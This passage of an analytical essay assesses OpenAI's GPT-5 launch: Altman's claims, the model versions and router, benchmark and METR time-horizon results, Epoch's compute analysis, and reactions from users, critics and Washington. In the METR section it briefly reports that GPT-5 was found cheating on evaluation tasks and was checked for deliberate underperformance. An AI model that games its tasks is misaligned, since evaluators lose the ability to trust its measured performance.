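That night Altman posted a picture on X of the Death Star, the space station in *Star Wars* that can destroy a planet. 9to5Mac's *How to watch OpenAI's 'longer than usual' GPT-5 reveal* calls the post a cryptic hint that something big was coming. The picture made no claim about what GPT-5 could do, but many people had just read that Altman had compared the model to the atomic bomb, so the post probably raised their expectations.

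At the livestream on 7 August, Altman made the comparison with a PhD much more strongly than the day before, when GPT-5 was described only as feeling like a PhD-level expert. In the transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, he says that GPT-3 was like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 was "maybe" like talking to a college student, and GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything, any area you need". Later in his introduction he dropped the word "like" and told viewers that they would get "an entire team of PhD level experts in your pocket".

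Mira Murati's comparison in June 2024 had started lower, with GPT-3 as a toddler, and had predicted PhD-level ability only "for specific tasks". Altman compared the two older models to people with more education, which made the step to PhD level shorter, and he extended that ability to "anything".

"PhD-level" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model answers hard questions in a field as well as someone with a PhD, or that it can do the original research that earns one. A model might be able to do the first without the second. The first demonstrations at the livestream tested neither ability. In one, GPT-5 explained the shape of aircraft wings for a parent helping with middle-school homework. In others, it wrote a eulogy for older ChatGPT models and built a website for learning French.

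Altman was more careful in an interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram around the same time. According to Versolexis' *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT-5 and What's Next*, he said GPT-5 was the first model he felt could give him "a pretty good answer" to more or less any hard question about science or technology. That is still a large claim, but a pretty good answer is a lower standard than a legitimate expert's answer.

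### Did OpenAI overhype GPT-5?

Outsiders could check some of the launch claims, most of which came from Altman's colleagues. In The Sun's *LIVE* (2025), another transcript of the livestream, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, calls GPT-5 the best coding model on the market. The head of the post-training team says it set a new high on SWE-bench, a test of real software engineering tasks, and outperformed most human experts on a test of reasoning about images. He also calls it OpenAI's most factual model "by far". Anyone can compare SWE-bench scores across rival models, but the claim about facts is harder to check because OpenAI had built new tests to measure it.

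The strength of these claims depends on which older model GPT-5 is compared with. Altman introduced it as "a major upgrade over GPT-4", though SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5, a new flagship AI model* (2025) prints the name as GPT-4o. Improving on either was a low bar, since OpenAI had released o3, a much stronger model than both, in April. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) went further and called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", which includes o3. "Significant leap" has no agreed size, but the phrase would have been hard to defend if GPT-5 had scored only slightly better than o3 on most tests.

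Many of Altman's statements were impressions. He said that he felt useless and that GPT-5 felt like an expert. He told journalists that he never wanted to go back to an older model, and compared doing so to giving up an iPhone's Retina display for a lower-resolution screen. Nobody can show that he didn't feel these things, but they are very weak evidence of how GPT-5 would perform for anyone else. His statements may still have raised expectations more than any test score, because they were vivid and easy to repeat.

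Altman hedged most of what he said about AGI. At the Snowflake Summit he declined to treat it as a single event, and at the briefing he said that GPT-5 was not AGI and explained why. His claim that GPT-5 was "a significant step along the path" to AGI is nearly impossible to test, because nobody knows how long the path is. Still, it would be unfair to say that OpenAI promised AGI in August 2025 and failed to deliver it.

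The charge of overhyping is strongest for two statements that Altman made without any such caution: that GPT-5 was smarter than people in almost every way, and that it was like a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything. Because the second claim covers "anything", a single field in which GPT-5 made mistakes no expert would make is enough to refute it. It also matters that Altman listed the model's shortcomings for journalists on the Wednesday but left them out of his introduction to the public livestream the next day, when he repeated that GPT-5 was a significant step towards AGI.

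## What OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and how it measured up

The name "GPT-5" covered several models of very different ability, and nearly all the published scores belong to the strongest. Many people who used ChatGPT in launch week got a weaker one, so the scores are a much better guide to what OpenAI could build in August 2025 than to what a particular user saw.

### Six versions and a router

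The system card from OpenAI lists six versions of GPT-5 and pairs each with an older model.

| Version of GPT-5 | Model it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Main | GPT-4o |
| Main mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| Thinking | o3 |
| Thinking mini | o4-mini |
| Thinking nano (developers only) | GPT-4.1-nano |
| Thinking Pro | o3 Pro |

The two "main" models answer straight away. The "thinking" models reason at length first, as o1 and o3 did. Pro is a setting of the Thinking model that gives it extra computing power to follow several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI reported that on more than 1,000 realistic prompts, outside experts preferred Pro's answers to ordinary Thinking answers 67.8% of the time.

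In ChatGPT, the router chose between a fast model and a slower one based on the type of conversation, how hard the question looked, whether the answer needed tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on usage data, including when people switched models manually. Once a user reached the usage limit, a mini model took over. OpenAI described the arrangement as temporary and planned to combine its parts into a single model.

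On launch day, two people could ask GPT-5 the same tricky tax question and form their opinions of it from different models. A paying ChatGPT user who picked "GPT-5 Thinking" from the menu got the successor to o3. If a free user phrased the question casually, the router could classify it as easy and send it to the successor to GPT-4o. A fault in the router that day made such mismatches more common. The free user may not have had access to full reasoning at all, because OpenAI warned that it could take a few days to reach free accounts.

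For developers, "GPT-5" means the reasoning model alone, without a router, and the fast ChatGPT model has a different name (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, 2025). Outside evaluators mostly tested the reasoning model. OpenAI ran its own launch tests at "high" reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

### The launch scores

OpenAI's headline coding result for GPT-5 was 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix a described fault in a real software project by changing the code. OpenAI reported 69.1% for o3 and 54.6% for GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from April 2025. On this test, GPT-5 also produced 22% less output text and made 45% fewer tool calls than o3.

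OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short instruction to check its solutions thoroughly, and said that the same instruction had not helped o3. OpenAI also left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they did not run reliably on its systems. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, its score would have been about 71%, and if it had solved them all, about 76%.

This matters for the comparison with rivals, which OpenAI's tables for developers leave out. Two days before the launch, Anthropic had announced a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks. As far as anyone could tell, the two models performed equally well, so SWE-bench gave little support to the livestream claim that GPT-5 was the best coding model on the market.

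GPT-5 did worse on ARC-AGI, the visual puzzles that had made o3 well known. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that GPT-5 scored about 66% on the original version and about 10% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier, scored about 67% and 16%. GPT-5 also scored below the 75.7% that an early version of o3 had reached on the original test in December 2024, though OpenAI never released that version.

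OpenAI's own tables allow a rough check of its claim of a "significant leap". Excluding tests of factual errors, they give percentage scores for both GPT-5 and o3 on 23 tests. The two models are within three percentage points of each other on 13 of these, and o3 is ahead on one of those 13, a simulation of airline customer service. Scores on tests of image understanding hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, o3 scored 83.3% and GPT-5 scored 85.7%.

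The other ten gains were more substantial, and a few were huge.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-style mathematics, with a coding tool) | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Following difficult instructions from developers (OpenAI's own test) | 47.4% | 64.0% |
| Telecom customer service with tools | 58.2% | 96.7% |
| Finding repeated items in a very long text | 55.0% | 95.2% |

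"Significant leap" fairly describes these five results but exaggerates most of the others. This unevenness helps explain why people disagreed so sharply about the model. Someone who used it to work through long documents or operate other software had a much better tool than before, while someone who asked it science questions would have struggled to notice a difference from o3.

OpenAI emphasized the improvement in factual accuracy most. On three tests of open-ended factual questions, o3 got between 5% and 24% of its claims wrong, and GPT-5 between 1% and 3%. But o3 was unusually inaccurate. GPT-4.1, an older and simpler model, had error rates of 0.7%, 1.1% and 6.7% on the same tests, against 1.0%, 1.2% and 2.8% for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore roughly matched GPT-4.1 on two tests and beat it on the third. OpenAI had made a useful fix to its reasoning models, but calling it a sixfold improvement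 depends on choosing o3 for the comparison.

OpenAI reported a more convincing gain in honesty. Researchers removed the images from a test of questions about scientific charts. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

According to the launch post, GPT-5 with reasoning matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases on an internal test of professional work in over 40 occupations, such as law and engineering. That was an impressive result in 2025, but GPT-5 did worse than experts in the other half, which fits poorly with Altman's "legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

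### METR's time horizon

METR tested the Thinking model before its release to learn whether GPT-5, or models that OpenAI might soon build on it, could pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating on the tasks, but also helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it had studied.

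METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, compares this with METR's figures of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous record holder. That is about 50% longer than o3's horizon and 25% longer than Grok 4's. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4.

The 95% intervals were wide, running from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours for GPT-5's 50% horizon and from 8 to 65 minutes for its 80% horizon. o3's interval overlaps most of GPT-5's, but the ranking of the two models is more trustworthy than either number. Much of the uncertainty comes from METR's choice of tasks, as METR explained that November, and a different choice would tend to move every model's estimate in the same direction.

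METR found that some of GPT-5's failures came from flawed tasks, which had ambiguous instructions or required tools the model didn't have. Without these failures, GPT-5's horizon would have been 2 hours 41 minutes, a figure that a commenter quotes in tdko's thread. In November METR tried dropping seven flawed tasks, which raised the horizon by about 28%, to nearly three hours. METR called this procedure highly biased because its staff looked for problems only in failed runs. They would therefore have missed any flawed tasks that GPT-5 passed by luck.

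In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR described the rate of improvement it had measured during 2025 as consistent with historical trends. A rough calculation supports this for GPT-5, which came out 113 days after o3. In that time, o3's time horizon of 92 minutes would have grown to about 133 minutes at the long-run trend of doubling every seven months, or to about 175 if it doubled every four months. METR measured 137 minutes for GPT-5, slightly ahead of the long-run trend and well short of the faster pace that some people had hoped for or feared. The gap between GPT-5 and that faster pace mattered a good deal to forecasters.

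It is unclear how much these results meant for practical work. METR had found, with GPT-5 among its examples, that AI agents generally do better on software tests than in messier settings. Earlier agents could solve hour-long programming problems and still make catastrophic errors when asked to stock a vending machine. METR had also run a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. The trial shows that models with a horizon of about an hour could fail to save skilled people any time, but it didn't test whether GPT-5, which came out later, would have helped.

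### The 2026 re-estimate

In January 2026 METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged set of tasks. GPT-5's rose the most, from 138 minutes to 214 (3 hours 34 minutes), with a new interval of just under 2 hours to 8 hours. METR attributed such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The new estimate falls inside the old interval, so the two are consistent, but a 55% rise for an unchanged model shows how uncertain the original figure was. The new estimate is probably a little high, because METR's later correction to its curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons.

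The revision also changes the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4. On METR's original figures, GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was 25-fold, and Altman's prediction that it would match the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was slightly too high. The re-estimate raised GPT-5's time horizon and lowered that of the March 2023 GPT-4 to 3.5 minutes, which makes the gain 61-fold. METR did not retest GPT-3, but if its old horizon of about nine seconds stands, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shrinks to 23-fold, and Altman's prediction looks too low.

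The time horizon can't settle whether the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of that range, so a large part of the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 fell within it. Most of the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 fell below 2 minutes, where longer tasks really are harder.

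### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second overall measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines a much wider range of benchmarks. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though Gregory Lewis would deny that any scale for AI has this property.

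In Epoch AI's table, o3 scores 147.1, Grok 4 146.9 and Claude Opus 4.1 144.4, so GPT-5 led the field by about three points at release. No other company's model in the table passed it until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1 in November. GPT-5 mini scored 145.9, slightly below o3. Because OpenAI had just removed o3, a subscriber who had relied on it and then hit the usage limit could end up with a weaker model, even with GPT-5 mini reasoning at full effort.

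The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, it should have risen a little over four points between o3 and GPT-5, but it rose three. GPT-5 scored 13.4 points higher than o1-mini, the first model in that trend, which is slightly more than the 12.6 points the trend implies. Neither difference means much, because o3's score is uncertain by about a point and a half either way.

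### Less training compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, whereas every previous GPT had used more than the one before.

Epoch's explanation is that new post-training techniques brought better returns than additional pretraining. In its illustration, these techniques cut the cost of reaching the same performance from $202 million to $22 million, and all of the savings came from pretraining.

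That gives a company a model as good as GPT-4.5. To beat GPT-4.5, the company can keep increasing post-training, which is cheap at first. The last three rows below extend Epoch's example by tripling the post-training budget each time.

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old approach | $200m | $2m | $202m | |
| New techniques, equal performance | $20m | $2m | $22m | |
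| Post-training tripled | $20m | $6m | $26m | 18% |
| Tripled again | $20m | $18m | $38m | 46% |
| Tripled again | $20m | $54m | $74m | 95% |

The first tripling of post-training compute raises total training compute by only 18% and helps at least as much as tripling pretraining would, so a company in a hurry would choose it. The third tripling nearly doubles the total, and the advantage shrinks. Epoch therefore expected the saving in compute to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

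OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5 and produced an even better model, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training needs many experiments and carefully prepared data, and the experiments are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding, and people had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023.

None of the dollar figures is an estimate of what OpenAI paid. In a note to the same article, Epoch puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million and guesses that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. That is well above the $202 million in the illustration. The tenfold saving is also rough. Epoch's claim covers only the final training run, and Epoch thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It is also unclear whether the compute of a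 large model used to write training material for a smaller one should count towards the smaller model's total.

The direction of the finding is more certain than the numbers, and it makes GPT-5 a poor test of whether larger pretraining runs still improve models. A good test would enlarge the pretraining run and keep the post-training the same, but OpenAI did nearly the opposite. If GPT-5 was disappointing, that is evidence about how much a few more months of post-training could improve a model of moderate size.

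GPT-4.5 is the more relevant case, and its record is mixed. Bigger pretraining raised its score on Epoch AI's index to 137.6, about eight points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is a large gain for a model without the new reasoning training. But less than two months later, OpenAI used other means to reach almost the same score with GPT-4.1, which scored 137.5 and was far cheaper to use.

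### Compared with what?

Whether GPT-5 was a big advance depends mostly on the model a person compares it with.

| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gain over o3 | Gain over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original horizon | 5.4 minutes | 94 minutes | 138 minutes | 1.5-fold | 26-fold |
| METR's January 2026 horizon | 3.5 minutes | 121 minutes | 214 minutes | 1.8-fold | 61-fold |
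| Epoch's index | 126.2 | 147.1 | 150.0 | 2.9 points | 23.8 points |

On the index, o3 had already covered 20.9 of the 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or 88%. Paying customers had been using o3 for nearly four months when OpenAI held its livestream. Counting METR's time horizons in doublings gives almost the same share, 88% on the original figures and 86% on the revised ones. Both measures depend partly on coding tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but only a large error in either would change the conclusion that most of the improvement came before GPT-5.

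The short gap between o3 and GPT-5 also explains why the last step was small. The index rose by about 0.8 points a month over that gap, about the same as its average over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR's original horizon doubled every 187 days over the longer period and grew at a rate of one doubling every 204 days over the shorter one. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best scores nearly doubled in April 2024, so the long-run averages include a slow first year. GPT-5 was perhaps a little behind the faster pace since then, but not nearly far enough behind to show that progress had stalled.

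The right baseline depends on the question. GPT-4 is the right comparison for judging Altman's March 2024 prediction, because he named it. For judging whether progress was slowing in the summer of 2025, o3 is better, allowing for the short time between its release and GPT-5's. For someone deciding whether to keep paying for ChatGPT, only the comparison with the model they were using the day before the launch matters.

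Most people had been using GPT-4o, the default in ChatGPT, which scored about 129 on Epoch's index. When the router sent their questions to the Thinking model, they got a model that scored some 20 points higher, a gain nearly as large as the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Their other questions went to the fast model, GPT-4o's direct successor. OpenAI reported that, with web search, the fast model's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error.

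## How users, critics and Washington reacted in August 2025

Although GPT-5 was more accurate, thousands of people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, mostly because they missed its manner. Others complained that OpenAI had bungled the launch, or that GPT-5 was not a major advance over that spring's models. Commentators often lumped these complaints together, although only the last has much bearing on how fast AI is advancing.

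### The rollout and the GPT-4o backlash

During the launch livestream, OpenAI showed bar charts whose bars did not match their numbers. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and one of the best-known critics of large language models, counted at least two in *GPT-5 hot take* and asked whether GPT-5 had made them. People who liked GPT-5 noticed the errors too. In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the launch a "messy release", with mislabelled charts and bugs in the live demonstrations.

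The router failed for part of the first day, and Altman wrote on 8 August that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Users also ran into tight usage limits, which Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* lists among the main faults of the rollout.

Even when the router worked, it was hard to know which model people were judging. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about using AI, described this problem in a remark that the developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. On one combined benchmark, GPT-5 ranked first at high reasoning effort but below GPT-4.1 at minimal effort, and ChatGPT could switch models within a single conversation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had the same difficulty collecting reactions for *GPT-5s Are Alive*, and OpenAI was changing the limits and the router while people wrote. A silly answer posted on 7 August is therefore weak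 evidence about the strongest version.

On the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour, according to Marcus in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. The bet was about whether OpenAI would be ahead of its rivals rather than about overall AI progress, so the odds could have fallen just as far if every company had been advancing quickly and Google a little faster than the rest.

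The GPT-4o backlash came from OpenAI's separate decision to remove its older models from most users' menus without warning. Some people had used particular models for particular jobs. Others were attached to GPT-4o and called its successor "flat" or "lobotomized". Altman said on 8 August that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and they had it by the following Tuesday, as the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reported. On 15 August OpenAI also made GPT-5's manner warmer.

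Marcus put the number of signatures on the petition at 3,000. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, according to the AI Safety Newsletter issue *AISN 61 OpenAI Releases GPT-5*, so the petition is better evidence of how strongly some people felt than of how many did. It is not evidence of a technical limit, because a chatbot's manner depends largely on choices its developer makes in post-training, and OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering. People can prefer the friendlier of two models even when the other is far more capable.

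Several writers drew the technical conclusion anyway. Calcalist treated the return of a "more than two-year-old model" as a sign of the challenges facing AI companies, though OpenAI had released GPT-4o only 15 months earlier, in May 2024. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025), the consultant Said Kaymakci wrote that the users' victory exposed "a plateau in technical development". His better argument in the same article, which holds whether or not progress has slowed, was that a company that can't replace a chatbot without chaos should not be left to supervise itself while it builds AGI.

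### What reviewers thought of the model

People who had used GPT-5 before its release mostly liked it. Mollick called it "a big deal" in his early review for One Useful Thing, *GPT-5 It Just Does Stuff*. Willison called it "competent" and his new favourite model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025).

Developers liked GPT-5's coding most. Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On* singles out the model's ability to use several tools at once. An agent that needs to read three files can open them together, but it has to finish editing a program before it tests the result. Telling these cases apart takes some intelligence, and the reviewers found that earlier models rarely tried and rarely got it right. An agent that can tell them apart finishes long jobs much sooner, which developers will notice but people asking simple questions won't.

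The less favourable reviews compared GPT-5 with what Altman had said about it. In MIT Technology Review, Grace Huckins called it "above all else, a refined product", and wrote that if it was a step towards AGI, it was "a very small step". The Verge's *GPT-5 failed the hype test* collects the model's mistakes, including a map of the United States with the invented states of "Krizona" and "New Jefst". The map became one of the most popular examples used to argue that GPT-5 was stupid, but it may be unfair to judge the model by it because, as Marcus acknowledged, some people argued that ChatGPT was still using an older model to draw pictures. He thought this was a poor excuse for a product that OpenAI had promoted so heavily. That is a reasonable criticism of the product, but it doesn't make the map evidence about the new language model.

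These reviewers all described an improvement of roughly the same size, although their headlines suggest more disagreement. Lambert called what users were getting "phenomenal" and noted that GPT-5 was first in every category on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, but he also wrote that it was "nothing like a step change". Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, judged it an incremental step on benchmarks and "meh" for experts, and thought it disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations. Understanding AI's reviewer found it the most capable model they had ever used, but not the breakthrough that people expected from the name. Huckins compared it with Altman's talk of AGI, while Lambert judged it mainly on price and against rival models.

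Commentators who hadn't followed the models closely were harsher. *How GPT-5 surprised me*, a syndicated column that the Oman Observer ran on 25 August 2025, describes a consensus that GPT-5 was "a dud" and perhaps a sign that progress was stalling. The columnist disagreed and was "filled with wonder and nerves".

### Had AI hit a wall?

Gary Marcus argued that each earlier GPT had been a radical advance on the one before, but that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4. He called the idea that scaling alone could lead to AGI a hypothesis, and wrote that after half a trillion dollars of spending it was time to move on. He wanted companies to combine neural networks with systems that reason explicitly over symbols.

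GPT-4.5 would have been better evidence for Marcus than GPT-5, because OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute. Wildeford mentions a rumour that OpenAI had considered giving the name GPT-5 to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, but judged none of them good enough. But by 2025 no leading company was relying on size alone. Scaling combined with reasoning training may still succeed even if pure scaling falls short.

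Marcus also has an older argument that does not depend on GPT-5. He thinks language models fail when problems differ from those in their training data (distribution shift), and that this is why GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess and misread pictures. By "a wall" he means "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." That is a much milder claim than most readers would take from the phrase, and it is compatible with a model that is exactly on trend. His evidence for "stuck" is mostly a list of mistakes, which can show that a kind of error persists but not whether it has become rarer. Whether errors are becoming rarer matters more for a forecast of AGI.

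In mid-August the phrase became a Financial Times headline, *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025). The article quoted Marcus calling GPT-5 the "central icon" of scaling towards AGI. It also quoted Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, as saying that people had expected "to discover something totally new" and hadn't done so. He was right, and this explains the mood well. But it is weak evidence about how fast AI was progressing, because the new development of that period was the reasoning model, which people had already seen in o1 and o3. Wolf still thought there was plenty left to build, "even if it's not AGI".

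The article's more substantial argument is that companies had used up the free text on the internet and were also limited by chips and electricity. Heikkilä and colleagues illustrated this with estimates that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on several thousand Nvidia chips and GPT-5 on hundreds of thousands of newer ones. A reader would conclude that an enormous increase in computing power had produced a small improvement, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

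Not all of the experts quoted in the article supported its headline. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, saw diminishing returns from models trained purely on text, but said that AI trained on video and other data was "definitely not hitting a ceiling". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the moment with the 1980s, when investors abandoned AI all at once. A panic like that could slow research even if the technology were sound, but it had not begun. Nvidia was worth $4.4 trillion, close to its record, according to the same article.

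Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton found GPT-5 consistently mid-tier across a range of tasks, though cheap and fast. Kapoor also pointed out that AI companies were sending engineers to work inside their customers' businesses, which he argued they would not do if they thought they were about to automate all human work. This is some evidence of what the companies expected in the next year or two, but weaker evidence of what they expected in the longer run. As Mowshowitz objected in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, a company that expected AGI in five years would still want revenue in the meantime. Mowshowitz also dismissed the mid-tier result, arguing that Kapoor must have tested the version for ordinary users. That argument is weaker, because the article doesn't specify the version and most outside evaluators tested the reasoning model.

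Newspapers and magazines also relied on benchmarks. New Scientist reported that on many of them GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. For Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a reporter asked which ones and was given two examples, HumanEval and MMLU. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3 solved none, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. GPT-5's gain was smaller in points, but only 33 points were left to gain after GPT-4. GPT-4 eliminated two-thirds of GPT-3's failures and GPT-5 eliminated four-fifths of GPT-4's, so by that measure the later step looks slightly bigger. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, GPT-4 had already scored 86%, so close to the maximum that the few points GPT-5 added can't show whether it was a large improvement.

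Cal Newport, a computer scientist who wrote about GPT-5 for the New Yorker, made a more relevant criticism. He concluded that post-training could produce incrementally better products but not continued large leaps (Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*). GPT-5's gains did come mainly from post-training, so their modest size is some evidence for his view. But post-training had also produced o1 and o3, the biggest advances since GPT-4. Understanding AI was more cautious, saying that reasoning training might also be reaching diminishing returns because there had been no further big jump in six months, though this was hard to know. Six months is too short to tell a slowdown from an ordinary gap between jumps.

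### The replies

Mowshowitz compared the reaction to the one in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called r1. Investors concluded that China had caught up, and technology shares lost about a trillion dollars in value. He thought r1 was good but well behind the best American models, and that people overrated it because they had heard it cost only $6 million, liked the app, and were seeing a model's reasoning written out for the first time. He thought people underrated GPT-5 for roughly opposite reasons. They assumed it had cost far more than it had, their first experience of it was bad, and o1 and o3 had already introduced the most impressive improvements.

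This is a good explanation of how people could misjudge GPT-5, but it isn't evidence that they did. To show that, Mowshowitz needed independent signs of progress. He cited the stock market, which had barely reacted to the launch. That is a weak sign because, according to Heikkilä and colleagues, investors cared more about ChatGPT's growing revenue than about whether AGI was imminent.

Dean Ball, who had just left a post as a White House adviser on AI, made a stronger argument, that models improved more between April 2024, when the best was something like GPT-4 Turbo, and April 2025, when o3 came out, than they had between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If the original GPT-4 is used in place of GPT-4 Turbo, which jump was bigger depends on whether one uses METR's first or revised time horizons. But the later jump took one year and the earlier one nearly three, so progress had almost certainly sped up.

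Ball's comparison refutes the complaint that OpenAI had made people wait two years for a minor update. But it can't show that progress was still fast in August 2025, because it ends with o3, which was released four months before GPT-5.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought people disagreed about the pace of AI progress because they were following different models. In a video that Mowshowitz summarizes, he said that AI was improving steadily at any given price and speed, but that the improvement looked faster to someone who compared reasoning models, and faster still to someone who compared the expensive "Pro" versions or the models that companies kept for themselves. A free user who went from GPT-4o to the fast GPT-5 and a subscriber who went from o1 to GPT-5 Pro could disagree completely about the pace even if both described their year accurately. The strongest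 models matter most for AGI, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check, so anyone who finds progress slow can fairly ask to see them.

Brundage recorded the video partly because of how the Financial Times had quoted him. The article at first included only his remark that people would naturally focus more on applications than on "abstract ideas like AGI". He had gone on to say that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly" and that much more was coming. According to Obsolete, the newspaper added the rest after he complained on X, but without a correction notice. Most people who read the article on its first day would have thought that Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, believed the prospect of AGI was fading.

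The defenders of rapid progress relied heavily on tests that a computer can mark. The same week, METR published research in which agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that was unusable as it stood, because of formatting, missing tests or general quality. Transformer reported this right after arguing that GPT-5 fitted METR's trend perfectly. The finding means that models are less useful than their test scores suggest. It would imply a slowdown only if that gap were widening, which the research could not show because it covered a single generation of agents.

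### Washington

On Saturday 9 August, two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He was referring to the prediction that one model would start improving itself, leave all others behind and quickly become a superintelligence. He said the leading models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were specializing. He added that five American companies were competing hard, and that people still had to set the models' goals and check their work. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he called this a "Goldilocks" situation and wrote that "Apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself."

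Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the full post, which does not mention GPT-5. Sacks praised "strong improvement" across the top companies and said that the situation could change. His argument is about how evenly ability is spread, and five companies can be level while all of them advance very fast. The close race shows that no company had pulled away by August 2025. But people who expect a runaway lead generally expect it to begin once AI can do most AI research, and nobody thought GPT-5 could do that.

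The economist Tyler Cowen, who reprinted the post, was "quite pleased with GPT-5" but shared Sacks's doubts about a sudden take-off. Lambert likewise thought that progress was healthy but that GPT-5 had put arguments for an exponential take-off under great strain.

Many people in Washington apparently thought GPT-5 had failed. Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety policy, wrote that "tons of people who barely use AI" had been asking him what would happen now that it had, though he disagreed that it had failed. This is an anecdote from one well-connected person, but it fits the fear expressed in Transformer that policymakers would come to believe AI progress was slowing and lose their sense of urgency.

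Heikkilä and colleagues also linked the mood to government decisions. Soon after Sacks's post, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Nvidia had designed them for Chinese customers, but Washington had blocked their sale that spring. According to the article, analysts believed that with AGI "no longer considered a risk", the administration had turned to making sure the world used American chips and models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, thought the new approach likely reflected a different belief about the chance of a sudden take-off.

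Mowshowitz replied that "causation doesn't run backwards in time", since the administration had settled on this course long before. It had already struck a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates, and Sacks had been describing the AI race in terms of market share for months. The dates support Mowshowitz. According to the newsletter of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, and the plan already included promoting exports of American AI. Nvidia had also announced in mid-July that the government would let it resume H20 sales. Only the arrangement for Nvidia and another chipmaker, AMD, to hand over 15% of their Chinese revenue came in August. Members of Congress from both parties objected to that arrangement, so a general loss of interest in the risks of exporting chips can't be the full explanation.

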